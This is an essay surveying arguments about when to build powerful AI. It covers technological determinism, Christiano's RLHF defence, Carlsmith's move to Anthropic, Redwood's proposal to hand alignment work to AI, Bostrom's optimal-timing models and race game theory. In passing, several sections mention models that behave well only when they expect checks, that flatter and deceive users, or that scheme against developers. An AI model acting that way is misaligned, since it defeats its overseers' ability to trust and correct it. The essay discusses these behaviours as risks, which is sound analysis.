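Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. For example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same method of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. They acknowledge that societies have held back nuclear power and human cloning, but nuclear power has good substitutes and cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them. They expect any nation that refuses AI to fall far behind quickly.

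Nuclear weapons are a mixed example, since only nine countries have them after eighty years. But if the founders are right, it's hard to see how building AI sooner does much good, because the more certain it is that somebody else would have built a technology, the less good or harm anyone does by building it first. If Bell had never filed his patent, the world would have had Gray's telephone at about the same time. By the founders' own estimate, the computing power for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so nobody could have brought it forward by much more than two years.

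Mechanize's founders avoid contradicting themselves outright by saying that people can change when a technology arrives but not whether it does. They accept that bans cause delays, and the case for slowing AI requires only a delay. If Mechanize can save 60 million lives by bringing AI forward a year, it can also take away a year of preparation, and the founders can't take credit for the lives while calling the lost year inevitable.

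In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) takes their message to be that if you can't beat them, you might as well join them. He argues that people can still choose to develop some technologies before others. Keller is a technological determinist and says his determinism is why AI worries him. Inevitability is a reason to doubt that a permanent ban would last, but not a reason to develop AI faster.

### Gradual automation or a sudden leap

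When they announced Mechanize, the founders bet that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary jobs rather than from "geniuses in a data center". Besiroglu told Patel that he expected the change to spread through many organisations, so economic forces would matter more than one company's whims. Erdil thought that AIs working within existing laws and norms would lose something by undermining them. If so, making AI useful across the economy may be safer than racing to build a superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher Zvi quotes, welcomed Mechanize as a step towards more specialised AI.

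Richard Ngo, whom Zvi also quotes, disagreed. Mechanize wanted to teach AI to complete long tasks with no clear measure of success, coordinate with others and change its priorities when something went wrong. Ngo called this one of the least specialised AI products he had ever heard a company pitch, and thought it led directly towards superintelligence. The same training data could help AI run an office or do AI research. Wide use doesn't necessarily keep people in charge either. Thousands of firms could each hand their decisions to AI until humans had little say, without any one company seizing power. Sevilla wants faster AI, but he worries more about this gradual loss of influence than about a violent takeover.

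Zvi accepts that speeding up practical automation could make sense if superintelligence is far away. According to Zvi, Besiroglu said that if AGI came as early as 2027, a runaway acceleration of AI research would be quite likely, because AGI that early would mean progress needed less computing power than he thought. The founders' case for gradual automation therefore depends on their long timelines. By November 2026, Erdil himself gave about a 20% chance that AI would outdo every human expert before 2029.

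## The case for safety work that also makes AI more capable

Some people who think AI is advancing dangerously fast still support safety research that speeds it up a little. A method that gets a model to do what people want usually makes it a better product too. Researchers who refused to work on such methods would give up many of the realistic ways of making AI safe.

### Christiano's defence of RLHF

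Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he explains why he still thinks this was right.

He starts by claiming that the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences, perhaps with help from other AI, and to train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expects simple versions to run into trouble, because people often can't tell what an action will lead to, and because an AI might behave well until it was strong enough to do irreversible harm. But he thinks it unclear whether these problems become fatal before AI has transformed society, and many possible fixes also rely on expensive human judgments.

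He also thinks researchers need basic solutions before they can make much progress on the harder problems. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on human feedback was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong if it worked. RLHF showed that it was practical and gave them real failures to study. More ambitious methods build on RLHF. In one of them, debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge.

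He argues that this work sped up AI only slightly, because safety researchers are a small part of the field, they aren't trying to speed AI up, and each extra researcher adds less than the last. RLHF became more valuable commercially as models improved, but by then somebody else would have developed it. His "wild" guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He thinks this put him among the 100 people who accelerated AI the most, but not the top ten.

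Finally, he thinks holding RLHF back would have produced a poor kind of delay, because people would have underestimated what models could do and progress would have jumped once they found out. He would rather that training the first transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a field that is still spending little can scale up suddenly. He expects most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, so he values time gained before then less.

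Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that each year of preparation removes about 5% of the remaining risk. Bringing powerful AI forward by four days then raises the risk by about one part in 1,800, so RLHF research only had to lower it by more than that to be worthwhile. Commenters on Christiano's essay made higher guesses, from one week to 16, for how much the release of ChatGPT shortened timelines. If RLHF was responsible for the full 16 weeks, the research had to lower the risk by more than about one part in 65.

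If somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers did less good as well as less harm by developing it. Christiano answers that it was useful to have RLHF early, before it mattered much commercially, so that safety researchers could move on to the next problem. But he admits that most of the follow-up methods didn't work well on the models of the time. He had expected debate and similar techniques to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. The objection he finds most compelling is that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods suited to small models.

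Christiano also concedes that most of the benefits aren't real if the whole approach can't work. Yudkowsky often dismisses such plans as too complicated to work. If he is right, the research isn't worth speeding up AI by even a few days. Christiano thinks these dismissals reflect little experience of getting complicated things to work, and that whether training will produce a deceptive AI despite simple precautions is an open empirical question.

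### Side effects and deliberate scaling

Christiano is much more sympathetic to the objection when researchers build bigger models sooner in order to study the dangers sooner. They advance capabilities more, because they are trying to make AI more capable. They could also wait to study problems that only appear in larger models until those models arrive, and meanwhile do the work that today's models allow. But researchers who avoid every side effect on capabilities will never do some kinds of safety research, however long they wait.

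He has said he finds the counterarguments from OpenAI and Anthropic unpersuasive, though he doesn't think the question is close to settled. He thinks that if people worried about safety have accelerated AI, they did so almost entirely by deliberately scaling up models, above all when OpenAI trained GPT-3.

He roughly estimates that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about advancing capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1% as a side effect. He thinks the same number of extra people working on capabilities might speed it up by 3%.

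Christiano would score a project by its safety progress minus *X* times the acceleration it causes, where *X* is the amount of safety progress needed to offset one unit of acceleration. A project with ten units of safety progress and one of acceleration scores 10 − *X*, and a project with one unit of safety progress and no acceleration scores 1, so the first is better whenever *X* is below 9. Refusing to accept any acceleration amounts to treating *X* as enormous, and he hasn't seen a calculation that supports this.

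Critics reply that nobody can measure these units, and that researchers who want to work on impressive models will tend to convince themselves that the sum is positive. These critics prefer a simple rule against improving general capabilities, even if it sometimes blocks a good project.

### Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, where he wrote about the risk that AI will seek power. In November 2025 he left for Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) agrees that capability restraint, meaning limiting or halting frontier development, is extremely important. But he argues that most kinds of restraint only provide time, and that somebody has to use that time to learn how to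 make frontier AI safe. A very long or indefinite pause might not depend on this work, but he doesn't want to rely entirely on getting one.

Frontier companies are well placed to do some of this work. They can study their strongest models and publish what they find, including evidence of danger. They can also push for regulation or a pause, so someone working inside one may be able to promote restraint as well as use the time it provides. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their value outweighs what the company adds to the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

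He doesn't think the decision depends on this. Someone can do good at a company that is bad for the world, and he thinks some safety researchers he knows at worse places are right to stay. By default, though, he expects an employee to strengthen whatever the company is already doing.

Much of the post is about his doubts. He is less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic does more good than harm, and he is wary of any argument that depends on the company making crippling commercial sacrifices. Imagining the industry without Anthropic can be misleading, because its staff would be doing something else, perhaps something better. Anthropic already employs so many safety researchers that groupthink is a danger. Even his own project might achieve little, since most of the risk from misalignment may come from AI that disobeys its instructions, however well people write them.

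Carlsmith gives a double-digit probability that AI will destroy humanity's future, and he thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that. The best plan he knows of for superintelligence is to "get lucky, or to get the AIs to solve the problem for us". He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk of trying to build it. The only viable justification he sees is that someone else may build it anyway, and he thinks a wiser world wouldn't let any company try.

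One reader called the post a full justification for not working at Anthropic and wanted its author to campaign for an international treaty instead. But his doubts are consistent with working there. He can believe that nobody should build superintelligence yet, and that while several companies are trying to build it, it helps to have worried people inside the most careful one. This assumes the other companies would keep going whatever Anthropic did. If they would slow down after Anthropic withdrew, its presence in the race does more harm than he thinks.

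### The negative alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost of building an aligned AI compared with an equally capable one that isn't aligned. A company in a race may be unwilling to pay it, so some researchers look for methods with a negative tax, which make AI both safer and more useful. Competition helps spread these methods, because even a company that ignores extinction risk has a reason to use them. The usual example is RLHF, which made chatbots less toxic and better at following requests, and which the leading companies all adopted.

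But a company that adopts safety methods because they are profitable will get the profitable kinds of safety. Customers notice rude or useless answers, but not when a model behaves well only because it expects to be checked.

A method can therefore have a negative tax in today's products without reducing the tax that matters most. Suppose a dangerous superintelligence would cost $100 billion to build and a safe one $150 billion. A training method that makes chatbots safer and 20% more useful might leave the $50 billion gap unchanged and bring in revenue that helps companies afford the dangerous version sooner. People who rely on a negative tax are assuming that the methods that improve products will still work on systems that could take over, and the success of RLHF in chatbots is weak evidence that they will.

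Donors also have less reason to pay for work that companies will do for profit. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), the AI safety research group Redwood Research expects companies to work hard at getting AI to follow instructions on short tasks whose results are easy to check, and probably to succeed. Redwood is more worried about abilities that companies may neglect.

### Speeding up only the capabilities that help alignment

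Redwood's proposal is mainly for a situation in which little time is left and people have to hand most safety research and strategy over to AI. That AI would need sound judgment on questions whose answers are hard to check, such as how to align its successors. Companies have stronger reasons to train AI for coding and AI research, where feedback is quicker. If judgment lags behind, then by the time AI can do good alignment research, its other abilities may let it deceive people without getting caught.

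Suppose alignment research requires a judgment score of 100, and a model's judgment score is 60% of its general capability. Researchers couldn't hand the work over to a model until its general capability reached about 167. If special training raised the share to 80%, a model at 125 would be good enough. The weaker model would be easier to control and less likely to be hiding dangerous goals. Redwood wants models to become good enough for alignment research earlier relative to the more dangerous milestones, without bringing those milestones forward.

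Redwood admits that "some general acceleration might be unavoidable". In most circumstances, it doesn't recommend making AI more useful across the board, because that would clearly speed up AI progress. It also says that a rushed handover would be hugely risky and that buying more time would be much better. Redwood guesses that after a good handover, AI would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks, given a lead of perhaps a month. But the proposal mostly assumes that somebody has already made sure the AI isn't scheming against its developers, which Redwood calls a large fraction of the difficulty.

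Critics deny that anyone can speed up alignment research this selectively. Poor judgment and unreliability on open-ended tasks also hold back capabilities research, so fixing them would probably speed up both kinds of research. Prompting models to think step by step, which looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers, helped inspire later reasoning models, a major advance in capabilities. Supporters can reply that outsiders are unlikely to improve on what rich companies are already doing, but then it's hard to see how the same outsiders could do much to improve AI's judgment.

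A separate objection is that a lack of skill may not be what prevents a handover. People would also have to trust the AI, and current models flatter their users and sometimes deceive them. On this view, researchers should work on trustworthiness directly and let AI's judgment improve as models get bigger. Better judgment could even be dangerous if an AI has bad goals it hasn't yet thought through, because it might then realise that they conflict with ours.

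The case for the proposal is strongest if people will hand safety research to AI within a few years. If they would instead use the time to negotiate a pause or develop ways to verify one, speeding up AI even slightly leaves less time for that work, and the new abilities may do little to make it go faster.

### Nielsen's objection

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that much alignment work, even when well intended, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He worries most about the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give people, even if it never escaped their control. By speeding up science, ASI could make it much easier to discover what he calls "recipes for ruin", such as an engineered pathogen that a small group could make.

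Alignment in the narrow sense doesn't remove this danger, because an AI that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to someone who wants to make a pathogen. Companies and armed forces need AI they can control, so the market already supplies this sort of safety, and Nielsen thinks supplying it speeds up the development of more powerful systems. Two years earlier, in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he had written that alignment work may be the only hope of building safe systems, but that the people doing it may be helping to bring about a disaster.

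Nielsen therefore denies that solving alignment would remove most of the risk. Christiano says he is most concerned about AI that is itself trying to cause harm, and someone with that concern could accept a good deal of acceleration in exchange for progress on alignment. Nielsen would accept much less. His objection applies best to methods that make AI obey whoever is using it. Training a model to refuse to help with weapons could reduce the danger he describes, at least while the developer controls the model. Carlsmith says the content of Claude's instructions matters partly because people seeking power could misuse AI.

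Other critics make a simpler argument, which applies even if rogue AI is the main danger. AI that does what people want is worth more money, and higher revenue pays for more chips and researchers, so advances in alignment almost always shorten timelines. Exceptions include a test that catches a model scheming and delays its release, but the argument applies to a lot of work that sounds purely protective. Christiano himself points out that AI confidently saying false things is a major obstacle to selling it, so research on honesty has commercial value.

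Christiano accepts much of this argument but denies that the effect is large. He also thinks it unwise to delay AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public keeps opposing new ones. That might keep taxes low, but everyone would still pay them under a worse system. Similarly, a world that neglected alignment might get powerful AI slightly later but be worse at controlling it.

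## How much delay a given risk justifies

A formal model can turn an estimate of the risk from AI into a length of time to wait, given how fast preparation lowers the risk and how much is lost with each year of waiting. People who agree about the risk and the pace of safety work can still arrive at waits of 9 or 39 years because they count different losses from delay.

### Launching now or never

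In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else now alive is on course to die too.

His first model offers only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means for any risk below about 97%.

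The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ · *m*₁)/(*q*₁ · *m*₀).

Here *m*₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1 in 40) and *m*₁ is that chance after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life, the threshold drops to about 33%, or 67% if life is also twice as good.

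The 97% figure compares building AI with never building it, so it doesn't mean that a 97% risk is worth taking today. Similarly, a patient who prefers having an operation to never having it may still do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon.

### How long to wait

A simplified version shows how the timing works. Ignore the years people live before the launch, and count only their chance of being alive for a launch that succeeds. Suppose the risk *p* starts at 50% and falls at a rate of 10% of its current level per year. Another year of waiting then raises the chance of success by about 0.10 × *p*. It also costs *m* × (1 − *p*), because a share *m* of the people who would have benefited die first. Waiting is best until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens when

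*p*/(1 − *p*) = *m*/0.10.

With *m* at 2.5%, the right-hand side is 0.25, so the time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 20%. That takes about nine years.

Bostrom's own formula also includes the years before the launch and gives 9.4 years for the same case. The table shows some of his results.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 99% |
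|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety work reduces it slowly but steadily. A short delay is enough if the work goes very fast, and if it achieves almost nothing, people die during the delay while the risk barely falls.

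In the first section's example, Ana put the risk at 20% and expected a year's work to cut it to 18%. Under this model, she should wait eight months. She favoured a full year because she thought the delay would reduce the value of a good future by only 0.2%. If it reduces that value by 2.5%, the two-point cut in risk only just makes up for the loss.

Once a successful launch adds many years to the average life, adding more barely changes the justified wait. If the launch made everyone immortal, the 9.4-year wait would shrink only to 9.1 years. But if it added 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give a wait of 19.5 years.

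The assumed death rate matters more, and it is too high for the near future. A constant 2.5% a year means about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. The average person has about 40 years left, but most deaths will come later because most people are young or middle-aged. At today's rate of about 0.75%, the simplified formula gives a wait of nearly 20 years instead of nine. The rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the right answer on these assumptions is between the two.

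If people discount future years of life at 3% a year, distant centuries count for less, and the wait Bostrom calculates rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and accounting for this caution as well raises the wait to 8.4 years.

The recommended delay depends much more on the model's assumptions when safety work is slow. With a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, the basic model favours launching immediately. Adding discounting changes that to a 29-year wait, doubling the quality of life changes it back to an immediate launch, and adding risk aversion changes it to a 4.4-year wait. These figures therefore offer little guidance to someone who expects slow progress on safety.

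The risk left at launch is large in many of the cases. In the version with all the refinements, if the risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch when it reaches about 21%, whether it started at 50% or 99%, though a higher starting risk means a longer wait. If the risk falls by 50% a year, they should wait until it reaches about 4%.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The basic model treats AGI as something people could switch on today. A later version separates the time until AGI exists from any pause between then and large-scale deployment. Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after AGI arrives, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first few months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

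In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away, the risk today is 50%, and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year until AGI arrives. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years, so the launch comes after 6.3 years. If people can speed up development as much as they like, the best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build AGI immediately and then pause for about four years.

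His assumptions imply an extinction risk at launch of about 19.5% on the faster plan and 15.4% on the slower one. The faster plan therefore brings the benefits forward by a little over two years but adds about four percentage points of risk. On a person-affecting view with discounting, the earlier benefits outweigh the added risk.

The plan depends on pausing before deployment. If people rushed to build AGI and deployed it immediately, they would face the full 50% risk. If they let development take its five years and also deployed without a pause, they would face about 30%. Hurrying therefore makes sense only for somebody who is confident they can pause. Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months, so it would need its rivals' agreement to pause for four years. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as pushing the work into military programmes or becoming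 a permanent ban.

Another version of the model allows for developers not knowing how dangerous their system is. The risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and the chance of failing a safety test equals the risk at the time. In the scenario with AGI five years away, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives an average pause of 3.0 years with tests and 1.5 years without them. The tests cut the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In a scenario where AGI is available today, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly increase the risk. It is better to decide in advance which test results would justify a launch than to fix a date, provided whoever is in charge respects the results.

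### Old people, young people and medicine

In the simplified formula, the best date also depends heavily on age. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live ten more years should want superintelligence now, while someone who expects to live another 70 should want to wait 14 years. A real child would gain from waiting even longer, since a child is unlikely to die in the next few decades.

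Bostrom infers that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, he thinks the best date is earlier, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects the view that living much past 70 adds little to a life, a view that would favour a significantly later date. He argues that people dread extreme old age because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

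Better medicine would make waiting less harmful to people alive today. Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, even without AGI, it might make sense to delay launch by 50 years, since most people alive today could still expect to be alive then. Some readers objected that he treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. The omission matters because someone who cares only about people alive today could spend money on ageing research instead of faster AI. In reply, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the optimal delay.

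### Counting people who don't exist yet

On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because it kills everyone alive. On an impersonal view, it also prevents all later generations from existing, which may be a far greater loss. On this view, deaths during a delay are still tragedies, but other people are born, and humanity can still reach a good future later. A year of delay is dangerous mainly because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might destroy humanity first.

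The simplified formula still works if *m* is the yearly chance of such a catastrophe. If that chance is 0.1%, *p*/(1 − *p*) has to fall to 0.01, so people should wait until the risk from AI is about 1%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls at 10% a year, it reaches 1% in about 39 years. Someone who counts only people alive now would launch after nine years, when the risk is still about 20%.

Bostrom had worked on the impersonal view much earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which he cites. That paper showed that even a very long delay in technological development can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, starting a year late would lose about a billionth of the total, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about ten million years.

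But an impersonal view doesn't always favour delay. In 2015 Open Philanthropy published a model of the effects of advanced AI arriving sooner. GiveWell's *Differential technological development* takes its risk estimates from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, where the median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI. The model spreads the other 14 points evenly over the years to 2100 and assumes that safe AI would end those risks. In the model, each year sooner that AI arrives therefore removes about 0.16 percentage points of other risk.

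On those figures, bringing AI forward by a year is worthwhile unless it raises the risk from AI by more than 0.16 percentage points. If halving the 5% risk would take 20 years of research, each year removes an average of only 0.125 points, so faster AI makes extinction less likely. If AI risk instead starts at 50% and falls by a tenth in the first year of waiting, that year removes five points, about 30 times the reduction from bringing AI forward.

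The 0.16 points may overstate the benefit of getting AI sooner. As GiveWell points out, AI might not eliminate the other dangers, and some of them may come from technologies that don't exist yet. If a dangerous technology would arrive in 2060 and AI in 2050, getting AI in 2049 instead doesn't reduce anyone's exposure to that technology. The author also had little confidence in the survey's estimates.

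Many people hold neither view strictly. A commenter on Bostrom's paper tried a compromise, in which people alive today are willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this allows a wait of nearly 20 years instead of 9.4 and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. Even a modest concern for future generations therefore changes the results for existing people considerably.

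The next table sets out the different answers, all for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| What counts | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now, who would live 1,400 years after a success | 9.4 years | 19% |
| People alive now, who would gain only 20 years | 19.5 years | 6% |
| 1,400-year lives, discounted at 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| The same, with life twice as good after the launch | 6.7 years | 25% |
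| The same, with aversion to risk | 8.4 years | 21% |
| People alive now, who give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations | About 20 years | 6% |
| Humanity's survival only, with other dangers at 0.1% a year | About 39 years | 1% |

### How much risk wealth is worth

Bostrom summarises *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) by the economist Charles Jones, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best running time depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of the utility function.

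A one-off gamble shows why. Set today's income at 1 and suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's income. With mild curvature, the value of a year lived at income *c* is 6 + ln *c*. A tenfold rise in income then raises the value from 6 to 8.3, which justifies a risk of extinction of up to 28%. With stronger curvature, the value might be 6 + (1 − 1/*c*). The same rise in income then raises it only to 6.9, which justifies a risk of up to 13%. Under this second formula the value never reaches 7, so no rise in income justifies a risk above about 14%.

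Extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. If AI also doubled everyone's lifespan, the acceptable risk in the second case would rise from 13% to 57%. Jones likewise found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces mortality. Someone who wants faster AI because they expect it to cure ageing therefore has a much stronger case for taking a large risk than someone who wants it to make the economy ten times larger.

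Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he later developed with Philip Trammell, argues for speed on grounds that don't depend on the interests of people alive today. As societies get richer, they value another year of life more and another purchase less, so they spend more on safety. Bostrom's summary describes a "time of perils", in which humanity is advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve the chance of surviving it, even while raising near-term risk.

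Suppose the period lasts 200 years with a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, or about 18% in total. If faster growth halves its length but raises the yearly risk to 0.15%, the total falls to about 14%.

Getting through a dangerous period sooner reduces risks that last as long as the period does, such as the yearly chance of nuclear war. It helps less with a danger that comes from taking a particular step. If the main risk from superintelligence lies in the launch itself, launching sooner doesn't reduce that risk and leaves less time to prepare. Faster growth would still help if richer societies spent enough on AI safety before the launch.

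### Objections to Bostrom's model

The most pointed criticism of the 97% figure starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the "risk" to be the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to certain death for 97% of people and 1,400 years of life for the rest. A commenter argued that almost anyone would find the certain deaths abhorrent. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the surviving 3% could rebuild. The refined models face the same objection at lower percentages, since a launch at 20% risk would be equivalent to killing one person in five to benefit the other four.

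Bostrom replied that the simple model isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, although the paper's table of thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". He said the model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and that he built the later models because this one leaves so much out. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even when the numbers match. That distinction may help a government deciding whether to ban AI, but it is less useful to a company that knowingly launches a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone, because launching it is more than allowing something to happen.

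Another objection is that the model includes no outcome worse than death. Several commenters feared that a nearly aligned superintelligence, or one that obeyed a few powerful people, could keep many others alive in misery. Any real chance of this would justify a longer delay, if delay made it less likely.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances. He correctly notes that launching immediately is sometimes optimal in Bostrom's models at a risk of 95%. In the basic model, this happens only if waiting brings no safety progress. With safety progress of 10% a year, the optimal wait at that risk is 15.5 years.

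Häggström's other complaints are harder to answer. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the impersonal view for future work. Häggström regards this as an escape clause. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish the half of the analysis that favours speed, and dreads policymakers taking it literally.

Bostrom told critics that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, but thinks it worth working out what each plausible view implies. He noted that his earlier papers had done this for the impersonal view, and that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction so long as everyone alive ends their days happily. Some readers called the view sociopathic,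 which is unfair because it gives equal weight to the life of everyone on Earth. But it does leave out many of those people's desire for humanity to continue after them.

Häggström similarly points out that the models measure how long and how well people would live, but not what they would choose. He suspects that an average person would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, and would think you mad for asking. Bostrom considers people's concern for their families but expects it roughly to cancel out, because old people would want a longer delay for their grandchildren's sake and young people a shorter one for their grandparents'.

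Häggström would at least require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and he finds it shocking that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* never mentions consent. In the comments on the paper, Bostrom accepted that in the surgery example the patient would presumably make the final decision. But nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone in the way that a patient can refuse an operation without stopping others from having it.

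## Whether restraint by some developers lowers the risk

In Bostrom's model, a single decision-maker picks when humanity launches superintelligence. In reality, several companies in at least two countries each choose their own pace. Someone can therefore believe that everyone should wait and still doubt that one company waiting would help. The usual reasons for doubt are that rivals will build what that company doesn't, that capabilities will jump suddenly when the pause ends, and that only the careful developers will hold back.

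### Rivals fill the gap

A company that pauses alone can delay the most advanced AI by roughly the length of its lead, because the next company will catch up and carry on, and leads are short. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) is a hostile account of an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November. It reports his estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By the same account, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was putting off its next large training run.

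A worse possibility is that a careless company takes the lead. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careful company builds powerful AI first and 30% if a careless rival does, and the careful company has a 70% chance of being first. The overall risk is then 23%. If the careful company stops for extra safety work, the risk if it builds the AI first falls to 16%, but it becomes less likely to be first. The delay lowers the overall risk as long as the company's chance of being first stays above 50%. If the company also publishes its methods, and the rival uses enough of them to cut the risk from its own AI to 28%, that threshold drops to about 42%.

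In Katja Grace's model in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, going as slowly as possible is the best choice even in a case that seems to clearly favor racing. The careful side's heavy investment in safety gets its rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more than the lost chance of winning. This result depends on the rival adopting what the careful side learns, and Grace admits that her models probably aren't very good.

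A leader that slows down may also put less pressure on its rivals to move fast. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Anthropic's racing leads others to race. If so, rivals would make up only part of the progress the leader gives up, but nobody knows how much.

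### The race as a two-player game

Grace argues that AI doesn't have to be an arms race, and she uses a simple game to show why. Two players each have ten units of wealth. Each can spend one unit racing to build powerful AI, or hold back. If only one races, it takes everything the other has. But if anyone races, there is some chance that both lose everything.

Grace worked through the case where that chance is 50%. The other two columns apply her rules to a lower and a higher risk. Each figure is one player's expected gain or loss.

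| What the players do | 20% risk | 50% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You race, your rival holds back | +5 | −1 | −10 |
| You hold back, your rival races | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both race | −3 | −6 | −10.5 |

At a 20% risk, racing is your better choice whatever your rival does. Your rival reasons the same way, so you both race and lose three units each, though you would both be better off holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), in which a company that slows down alone is worse off. At 50%, your best choice is to do whatever your rival does. At 95%, holding back is better even if your rival races, because there is almost nothing to win. With these payoffs, the best strategy changes at 45% and again at 90%.

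For two rival developers, slowing together is better than racing together at every level of risk, but slowing while the other races is a mistake when the risk is 20% or 50%. At 50%, a developer should slow only if it is more than 80% confident that its rival will too. At 60%, an even chance that the rival will slow is enough. So if both developers come to believe that AI is more dangerous, they need less trust in each other to cooperate.

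At 20%, trust isn't enough, because a player certain that the rival would hold back could gain by racing in secret. Verification can fix this if the rival discovers the cheating early enough to start racing as well. The cheat then expects to lose three units instead of gaining five, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time exceeds 62.5%.

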